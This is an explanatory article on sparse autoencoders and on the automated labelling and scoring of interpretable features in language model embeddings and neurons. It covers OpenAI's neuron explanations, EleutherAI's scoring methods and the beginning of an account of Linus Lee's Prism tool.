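# Automated labelling and editing of interpretable features in language model embedding spaces

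## Embeddings, features and sparse autoencoders

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a piece of text. The list has a fixed length, usually hundreds or thousands of entries, whether the text is a three-word query or a full page. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can compare two texts by comparing their numbers. Much of modern search, clustering and text classification works this way. Mathematically, the list is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A model's embedding space, also called its latent space, is the space of all the vectors it can produce.

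People cannot read an embedding directly because it is a list of numbers, with nothing to indicate which property of the text each number reflects. Researchers have therefore built tools that split embeddings into features, each meant to represent one property. A second language model describes each feature in words, and a user can then strengthen or weaken individual features.

### One vector per text or one per token

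A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. Layer by layer, these vectors take in information from the surrounding tokens. A text-generating model uses them to predict the next token and has no need of a single vector for the whole text. An embedding model does need one. The most common way to get it, according to Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, is mean pooling, which averages the n token vectors coordinate by coordinate:

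s = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Developers also train the underlying model on tasks such as judging whether two sentences are similar, which changes the token vectors so that their average represents the whole sentence.

Most research on features concerns the token vectors. *Latent Terms* (2026) describes this as the usual practice for language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first appeared in 2024) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with a separate set of active features for every token. Features at this level can be very narrow. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) report one that is active only on some apostrophes. The features of a whole-sentence embedding tend to concern the sentence's topic or structure. Examples in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*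 (2026) include critics' reception of music, severe storm damage and the punk band the Ramones.

If each token vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by an activation that gives the feature's strength, then averaging a sentence's token vectors also averages the activations. This hides how each feature's activation was spread across the tokens. In a ten-token sentence, a feature with activation 0.3 on every token and a feature with activation 3 on only one token both average 0.3. Tehenan and colleagues make this point about steady and spiking features in general.

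### Why single coordinates are hard to read

There is no reason to expect the individual coordinates of an embedding to have clear meanings, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains. One could apply a random invertible transformation to every vector and undo it in the next step of the computation. This would change every coordinate but leave the model's behaviour the same. Nothing therefore singles out the original coordinates, and if embeddings represent meaning in a regular way, they do so through directions, which can point anywhere in the space. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, examined single coordinates in the language model BERT and found that they had no clear meaning.

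Some layers inside a network apply a function to each coordinate separately, which gives those coordinates, called neurons, a special role. Even these are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

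The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its space has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too.

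### Three features in a plane

A small example shows when this trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose three feature directions of length 1 lie in a two-dimensional space, at 120 degrees to one another. A feature's reading is the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction, or zero if the product is negative. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

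| Active features | Dot products | Reading after negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| The first only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Although the three features share two dimensions, the reading is perfect when only one is active. When two are active, the reading gives the right pair, but each at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the vector is the same as that of a text with no active features.

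So the arrangement works well if features rarely occur together. If each of the three is active in half of all texts, independently of the others, then 57% of the texts with any active feature have more than one, and the readings are mostly wrong. If each is active in one text out of a hundred, the figure falls to about 1%. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible features are active in any one text.

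Elhage and colleagues observed small networks learning such arrangements in training. They gave a network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so one active feature produces a small positive reading on two others, and setting negative readings to zero no longer removes the interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls this positive interference harmful. The networks learned to suppress it by subtracting a small amount from every reading.

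Elhage and colleagues used toy networks with invented data, and were unsure how much would carry over to real ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) sets out how the mathematics generalises. Suppose at most K features are active in any text. If two different sets of activations gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero. If no such combination exists, every vector has only one possible set of activations, however many features there are in total. The triangle meets this condition for K = 1, since no two of its directions cancel, but not for K = 2.

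Peng and colleagues reasoned that if real embedding models are built like this, separate attempts to find their features should keep finding the same ones. They tested this on two large embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while for principal component analysis, an older method, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%. This is good evidence that many of the directions are properties of the embedding model rather than artefacts of the method. It doesn't show what the other 30% are, or whether the recurring directions have meanings that people would recognise.

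### The sparse autoencoder

The tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few feature directions out of thousands. It has two parts. The encoder turns an embedding x into a long list of activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of the embedding, x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. E and D are tables of learned numbers, and b and c are learned offsets. As in the triangle example, the encoder takes the dot product of the shifted embedding with each row of E, one row per feature. It then adds an offset that can filter out weak interference, and discards negative results. Each column of D is a feature direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the results.

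Training adjusts all these numbers over many embeddings to make a loss as small as possible. In the older version the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where m is the number of features. The first term is the squared difference between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every bit of activation, and λ sets the price. Without the penalty there would be endless ways to write the same embedding, since the features outnumber the dimensions. Developers also fix the length of each feature direction at 1. Otherwise the network could dodge the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

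Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule from earlier work on images and other data. The top-k rule keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

The loss is then the reconstruction term alone, and the developer sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues used this version on embeddings of whole scientific abstracts in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Their three main autoencoders kept 16 of 3,072 features, 32 of 6,144 and 64 of 9,216, which is under 1% in each case.

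An encoder of this kind has a limited ability to recover feature strengths, partly by design. In the triangle with two active features, someone who knew that activations are never negative and that at most two features are active could work out the true strengths, 1 and 1. A single layer of dot products cannot get both the one-feature and the two-feature cases right. Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger methods because they are harder to run on billions of vectors and might recover features that the language model itself cannot use.

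### Shrinkage, dead features and reconstruction error

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that activations come out systematically too small. Wright and Sharkey's *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) illustrates this with a single feature whose true activation is 1. If the autoencoder outputs an activation of a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder outputs 0.9. More generally, a true activation of g becomes g − λ/2, or zero if g is less than λ/2. In the small language model Pythia-70M, the reconstructed vectors were on average less than 90% as long as the originals in every layer but the last.

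The top-k rule removes the cause. Gao and colleagues checked by freezing the choice of active features and then searching for the activations that would rebuild the vector best. In autoencoders with the L1 penalty the best activations were higher on average than the reported ones. In top-k autoencoders they were not. The rule does assign the same number of features to a plain text and a complicated one, which Gao and colleagues themselves consider probably not ideal. Other variants address one or both problems:

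- The Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues decides which features are active separately from how strong they are.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.
- BatchTopK spreads a budget of active features over a batch of texts, so that some texts get more than others.

The choice of k matters as much as the choice of variant. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment with 128 artificial features whose true directions were known. A top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 and only 23.4% with k = 50.

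Many features in a large autoencoder are dead, meaning that they never activate. Training adjusts a feature only through the texts that activate it, so a feature that stops activating early tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could end up dead. Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by periodically resetting them to match vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead added a second loss, which trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed, and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. In their largest autoencoder, 7% of the 16 million features were dead. O'Neill and colleagues used a similar loss and finished with no dead features.

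Reconstruction error is the part of the original vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, x − x̂. Its size is easy to compute but hard to interpret. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real vectors inside GPT-4 with the output of their 16-million-feature autoencoder, the autoencoder scored 98.2% on one standard measure. The zero point of that measure is a model with all its vectors at that layer set to zero, which is very easy to beat. By another measure, GPT-4 with the replaced vectors predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. GPT-4 evidently relied on what the autoencoder left out, even though the error was numerically small.

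A small reconstruction error does not guarantee meaningful features. An autoencoder with an unlimited number of features could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but those features would be uninformative.

### Forerunners

Sparse rewriting of sentence vectors is older than the current tools. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, rewrote sentence vectors of 500 numbers as combinations of a few directions out of 2,000, and also tried a top-k rule inside the network that produced the vectors. One resulting feature picked out image captions in which something lies on something else. They scored each feature automatically by the average similarity of the ten sentences that rank highest on it. On image captions, rewriting raised the score modestly, from −3 for the original vectors to −2.86,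 while random pairs of sentences scored −3.12. Yun and colleagues moved to token vectors and fitted one set of directions to all twelve layers of BERT. One of their features picked out "left" in the sense of departing, and by the fourth layer it separated the verb from other uses of the word about as well as a version of BERT trained for the task. Cunningham and colleagues then applied an L1 autoencoder to the Pythia models and had a language model label and score the features. These scored better than neurons, principal components or random directions in the early layers, but barely better in the last. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the feature was active. Its direction depended noticeably on 27 neurons, so a neuron-by-neuron search would have missed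 it. O'Neill and colleagues returned to whole texts, applying the method to embeddings from a large commercial model.

### From features to edits

The later tools share four steps. A developer first trains a sparse autoencoder on a large set of embeddings to find features. Then a language model, the explainer, reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and writes a label describing what they have in common. A scorer, usually also a language model, uses the label to predict where the feature will be active, and the score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. Labels vary greatly in quality. Among the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list, the label about the letter W scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no predictive value.

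The last step is the edit, also called steering. A user changes some of the activations, turning z into z′, and the decoder produces a new vector. Setting an activation to a fixed value, often zero, is known as clamping. The reconstruction error matters here, because there are two ways to build the edited vector:

x′ = Dz′ + b

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

The first formula discards the reconstruction error, so even an edit that changes no features alters the embedding. The second adds only the intended change to the original embedding, so it keeps everything the autoencoder failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the first makes it hard to tell the effect of the edit from the damage done by imperfect reconstruction. The second avoids this problem, but it may still give a vector that the model would never produce from a real text.

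## Language models as labellers and judges: the OpenAI and EleutherAI systems

Large-scale automatic labelling of the parts of a language model began in May 2023, when OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The researchers labelled neurons because sparse autoencoders for language models were not yet in common use. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote and scored the labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Both models are now obsolete, but the method is still in use. In 2026 a feature page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, still carried labels made with OpenAI's prompt format, including "phrases related to simulator programs".

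### Labelling a neuron and predicting its activations

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), a later attempt to improve OpenAI's system, describes the original set-up. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations. The prompt listed each token on its own line with its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 answered with a short label, such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s".

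To score the label, OpenAI used simulation. In a separate request, GPT-4 received the label and some new excerpts, without the activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for each token. Because GPT-4 assigns a probability to each possible number, the system could take the probability-weighted average as its prediction. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a over all the tokens:

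score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

In the text "We won't stop singing tonight", with each word counted as one token, a neuron might have activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 0. If the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, the score is 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. If it also predicts an activation of 5 on "won't", the score falls to 0.875.

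Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 is running, and measures how much GPT-2's next-token probabilities change:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is the change caused by using the predicted activations. D(average) is the change caused by fixing the neuron at its average activation, which requires no label. A perfect label would score 1, and a label no better than the average activation would score 0. This test took too much computation to run on every neuron, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation, which agreed with it reasonably well. Human judges also tended to prefer the labels with higher scores, which gave some reassurance that GPT-4's labels were useful to people as well as to GPT-4.

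### Scores for 307,200 neurons

Most of the labels were poor, with an average score of 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reanalysed the data. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and judged most of these neurons to be "not very interesting". A later count found about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a share of 0.33%, which is too low because it is based on 1,000 neurons. Lee and colleagues found that the best 1,000 scores ran from 0.83 to 0.98, so that figure leaves out every neuron between 0.80 and 0.83. The best-labelled neurons were mostly in the first few layers, and scores fell with depth. Scores also fell steeply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models.

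Human contractors also wrote labels, which scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, so GPT-4's weakness at writing labels can't be the only reason for the low scores. Either many neurons have no short description, or GPT-4 was bad at predicting activations even from a good description.

Several changes raised the scores. One was to have GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own label, then revise the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Scores also rose slowly with the size of the explainer, and were higher for models trained with a different activation function. Lee and colleagues simplified the prompt to the plain excerpt followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens, which cut it from 2,338 tokens to 959. The average score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but only from 0.121 to 0.124 with GPT-4, so the wording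 of the prompt was not what limited GPT-4's scores.

The largest gain came from using directions other than individual neurons. OpenAI started with random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 label each one, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. This fits the idea that neurons are polysemantic and that other directions are easier to describe, but it is weaker evidence than the gap suggests because the procedure optimised the directions for the same score that OpenAI reported.

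### Testing the labels with the highest scores

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, asked whether even the highest-scoring labels were accurate. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8, and treated each as a claim that the neuron activates on all strings that fit the label and on nothing else.

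Such a claim can fail in two ways, so Huang and colleagues built two sets of sentences per neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each in a sentence. For the second, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

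Average precision was 0.64, meaning that, on average, a neuron did not activate on 36% of the strings that fitted its label. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Average recall was 0.50, so on average half of the strings that activated a neuron did not fit its label. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R), averaged 0.56. Labels paired with randomly chosen neurons scored zero.

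A high simulation score can easily hide errors of this kind. OpenAI computed it on only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share p of all excerpts contains it, the chance of this is

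1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label could get a perfect score even though half of what it claims is false.

Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between the F1 scores and the simulation scores, but this is weak evidence about how the two are related, because all 300 labels had simulation scores in the narrow range above 0.8. Their test was also stricter than OpenAI's claim. They counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 meant the label accounted for most of the neuron's *strongest* activations. This difference may explain part of the low recall, but it does not explain the low precision, because a neuron that does not activate on "Thursday" is not responding to days of the week.

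Part of the problem was vague wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to". Others gave a general category followed by a special case, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to question marks.

The second half of the study tested the neurons' causal effects. If a neuron represents years, changing its activation should change what GPT-2 writes about years. Huang and colleagues illustrate the test with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should continue with 2024. The tester runs this prompt but replaces the neuron's activation with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should become 2001. The tasks they ran on GPT-2 XL followed the same pattern and included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and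 naming a country's capital.

They found no task in which changing a single neuron had such an effect, so they tested groups. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they ranked the neurons by how well a matching label had scored and replaced the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. In most tasks this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by their actual activations on the relevant words worked far better in every task. In the first layer, replacing the top 20% chosen this way produced 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. Some neurons therefore did have a causal role, at least as groups, but the labels did little to help find them. OpenAI had warned that its labels described only how a neuron's activation correlated with the input text, and left out the neuron's effects.

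### Showing the explainer weak activations as well as strong ones

By 2024 researchers usually labelled the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and there were millions of these features. The research organisation EleutherAI released an open-source pipeline for labelling them in July 2024. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the developed version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, first posted in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They applied it to autoencoders for two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and used the larger Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer.

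The pipeline runs ten million tokens of text through the model and records where each feature is active. Rare features are a problem at this stage. In the Gemma autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 15% never activated in the sample and 30% activated fewer than 200 times. For the others, the explainer receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. The text stays intact, unlike in OpenAI's format, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed after the excerpt.

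OpenAI had shown only the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues compared this with choosing examples at random and with stratified sampling, which divides a feature's activations into ten equal groups from weakest to strongest and draws the same number from each. They scored the resulting labels by three methods explained below, for all of which pure guessing gives about 0.5. The medians were:

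| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Scores varied much less between the three sampling methods than between features. For labels made from the strongest examples, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83.

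Choosing between the strongest examples and examples from the whole range can greatly raise or lower the score of a single feature's label. One feature responded most strongly to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. From the strongest examples, the explainer wrote a label about buffers only, which scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, and the wider label scored 0.93. Another feature responded to food, often leftovers. The explainer recognised this from the strongest examples, and its label scored 0.89. With examples from the whole range, it missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

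### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires predicting an activation value for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is unnecessary for sparse features. Such a feature is inactive on almost all tokens, so its activations vary mostly in whether it is active and less in how strongly. They therefore treat a label as a classifier that should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

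For the detection score, the scorer receives the label and five excerpts at a time, in random order, and outputs 1 for each excerpt it classifies as fitting the label and 0 for the others. The score is the share of correct answers. The main experiments used 100 activating excerpts per feature (ten from each tenth of the activation range) and 100 non-activating ones.

Fuzzing works in the same way, except that some tokens in each excerpt are marked. The scorer judges whether all the marked tokens fit the label. In some excerpts the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature was active, and in others they are tokens on which it was not.

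An example with invented numbers shows how the two scores treat an inaccurate label. EleutherAI uses the case of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". At OpenAI, Leo Gao had found a "don't stop" neuron during the 2023 project and was the first there to notice that the labels were too broad. Suppose the test has ten activating excerpts, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten random non-activating excerpts, none containing "stop". Suppose also that the scorer applies the label correctly every time.

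The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but neither detection nor fuzzing reveals the error. In detection, the scorer answers 1 for all ten activating excerpts and 0 for the other ten, so the label gets 20 out of 20. For fuzzing, suppose that ten excerpts are correctly marked around "stop" and ten are marked around other words. The scorer accepts the first ten and rejects the rest, so the label again gets 20 out of 20.

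The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. In both detection and fuzzing, the scorer wrongly rejects the four excerpts with "won't stop", so the label gets 16 out of 20 on each test. The narrow label therefore loses marks for omitting these cases, although the broad label loses none for covering too much.

Now replace five of the non-activating excerpts with sentences about bus stops and cars that stop at traffic lights. The results for detection change as follows:

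| Label | Correct with random excerpts | Correct with five other uses of "stop" | Precision in the harder test | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'stop'" | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 67% | 100% |
| "'Stop' after 'don't'" | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 100% | 60% |
| "'Stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% |

Only the harder test separates the broad label from the correct one, and random sampling seldom produces it. If one non-activating excerpt in 500 contains "stop", a sample of 100 will include at least one only about 18% of the time. Simulation has the same weakness, because a scorer that predicts activation on every "stop" can still get a high correlation, as EleutherAI notes. Human raters don't solve the problem if they see only a feature's strongest examples, because they then measure only recall, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025). EleutherAI proposed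 taking the non-activating excerpts from features with similar directions, which would be more likely to contain near misses, but did not make this part of the standard score.

Real labels can also do well on one test and badly on the other. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because…". Its label, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, "is" was marked, so the scorer could match it to the label. In detection, nothing was marked, and the label was useless for picking out the right sentences because a great many sentences contain such a verb. Using both tests shows whether a label identifies the right words, the right contexts or both.

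Fuzzing did not work well at first. In the 2024 version, EleutherAI found that the scorer agreed with detection on correctly marked excerpts but did badly at rejecting wrongly marked ones, even though the wrong marks were placed at random.

Detection carries over directly to the features of whole-text embeddings. Fuzzing does not, because there are no active tokens to mark.

### Surprisal, embedding and intervention scores

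Two other scores replace the scorer's yes-or-no answers with a number for each excerpt. The surprisal score starts from the idea that a good label should make an activating text easier to predict. A language model reads the label z and then computes the probability of the excerpt x. It does the same with a fixed uninformative label z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The value of the label for that excerpt is

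v(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

This value should be higher for activating excerpts than for others. The final score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen activating excerpt has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

The embedding score treats the label as a search query. A small embedding model turns the label and excerpts into vectors, and the cosine similarity between the label and each excerpt replaces v(x). The final score is again the AUROC. Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not give noticeably higher scores. The method fails where a label describes grammar rather than subject matter. One feature was active on words such as "plus", and its label mentioned logical operators and conjunctions. The label scored 0.73 on simulation but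 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence that contains "plus" is not similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions.

All of these scores concern the texts that activate a feature. The intervention score concerns what the feature does to the model's output, which Huang and colleagues had found the old labels unable to predict. Its labels come from a different procedure. The explainer sees ten prompts and, for each, the next tokens whose probability rises most when an edit strengthens the feature. From these it writes a label for what the feature promotes. To score the label, Paulo and colleagues let the model continue 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once with the edit and once without. A language model then reads each continuation and computes the probability of the label:

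S = average of log p(z | text with the edit) − average of log p(z | text without it)

A positive score means the edited texts make the label more likely. An extreme edit could get a high score just by forcing the model to repeat one word, so Paulo and colleagues compare only edits of equal strength. They define strength as the average KL divergence, which measures how far the edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

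Intervention scoring picked up features that the other methods missed. One feature in a late layer of Gemma caused the model to write words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern, and its ordinary label scored only 0.6 on detection. In the same layer, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low detection or fuzzing score may therefore mean that the label should describe the feature's effects instead of its inputs. As controls, Paulo and colleagues shuffled the labels among the features and tested an untrained autoencoder with random directions. Both scored lower than the real labels on the trained features. Intervention scores were low in early layers and higher near the output, where an edit passes through fewer later steps.

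### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 labels by simulation and by the four methods based on activating texts. The table gives the Spearman correlations, which compare how two methods *rank* the labels:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
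| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing agree well because both depend on finding the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal, which both assess the excerpt as a whole, also agree well with each other. The two pairs agree little, and detection falls between them, though closer to embedding and surprisal. A label's score therefore depends heavily on what the method tests, and a score such as 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

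Even fuzzing and simulation can differ sharply on a single label. A label about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could do well in fuzzing just by recognising that the marked tokens belonged to a web address. In simulation it had to predict which parts of the address activated the feature, which the label did not specify.

As an outside check, human raters scored from 1 to 4 how well 81 labels described the feature in about 700 excerpts. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding. The top rating was for labels that describe token activations, which probably favoured the token-level methods.

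Paulo and colleagues also scored human-written labels for 100 features. The human and Llama labels scored almost the same on fuzzing (0.75 and 0.76) and the same on detection (0.74), but the human labels scored higher on simulation (0.36 against 0.29). Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than Llama, were no better than Llama's on fuzzing and only marginally better on the other methods. Models may have caught up with people at this task since 2023, but the higher simulation score suggests that the human labels contained some detail about particular tokens that the easier tests could not measure.

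The scores support the move from neurons to features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median detection score was 0.83 for the features of a large autoencoder and 0.53, close to guessing, for neurons. The neurons scored this low even after Paulo and colleagues made them sparser by counting only the 32 most active ones on each token. The gap was smaller in Gemma, with 0.74 for features and 0.59 for neurons.

### What scoring costs

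Price was a large part of the case for the new methods. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

| Method | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation gets the predictions for a whole excerpt from a single request. It needs the scorer's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which the providers of the leading closed models did not make available. Anyone using those models had to use the slower form, which cost about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Simulation also depends more on a strong scorer. Replacing Llama with Claude as the scorer raised the median simulation score from 0.29 to 0.33 for the same labels but left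 fuzzing scores unchanged, so a fair comparison would set simulation with Claude against fuzzing with Llama.

Writing labels costs much less than scoring them by detection. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200, and that running detection on all of them with Llama would cost nearly $6,000. The embedding score costs about $50 per 100,000 features. Although it agrees weakly with human ratings, they suggest using it for a first pass to separate the clearly bad labels from the promising ones.

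## Prism: labelling the features of sentence embeddings

Linus Lee's Prism labels the features of sentence embeddings, whereas the OpenAI and EleutherAI systems label parts of text-generating models. Prism is a public web tool in which a user can browse an embedding model's features, or enter a text and see which features it activates. Lee, then a research engineer at Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, did most of the work between December 2023 and February 2024 and revised his account of it in June 2024. He explained in *Seeing Like a Language Model* (2024) that the name refers to the way a prism spreads light into a spectrum.

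Lee aimed to build better tools for reading and writing. Music producers can adjust a recording by frequency, bringing out the voices while leaving the bass alone, and Lee wanted writers to have similar controls for tone or topic. He chose sentence embeddings over token vectors for this purpose because people think in sentences and paragraphs, not pieces of words. He also saw an embedding as a stored representation of a finished text, whereas a token vector holds whatever the model currently needs to continue the text. And as far as he knew, nobody else was applying sparse autoencoders to embeddings.

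Later evidence supports the choice of larger units. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on the same billion tokens of text. One used single token vectors from the language model Qwen3.5-9B, and another used averages over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens. They drew 1,000 features at random from each and collected ten texts that strongly activated each feature. A feature passed if at least six of its texts shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Averaging about doubled the pass rate, from 17.2% to 34.8%.

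### Training the autoencoders

Lee used his own embedding models, called Contra, which he describes in *Bottleneck T5*. An encoder compresses a text of up to 512 tokens into a single embedding of length 1, and a decoder turns the embedding back into text. Prism needs a decoder to turn edited embeddings into text, and few embedding models have one. Lee trained the models on English Wikipedia with 30% of the tokens masked, so they had to fill in missing words as well as copy the others. The decoded text is close to the original but not always exact. For example, "My name is Linus" comes back as "I'm named after Linus".

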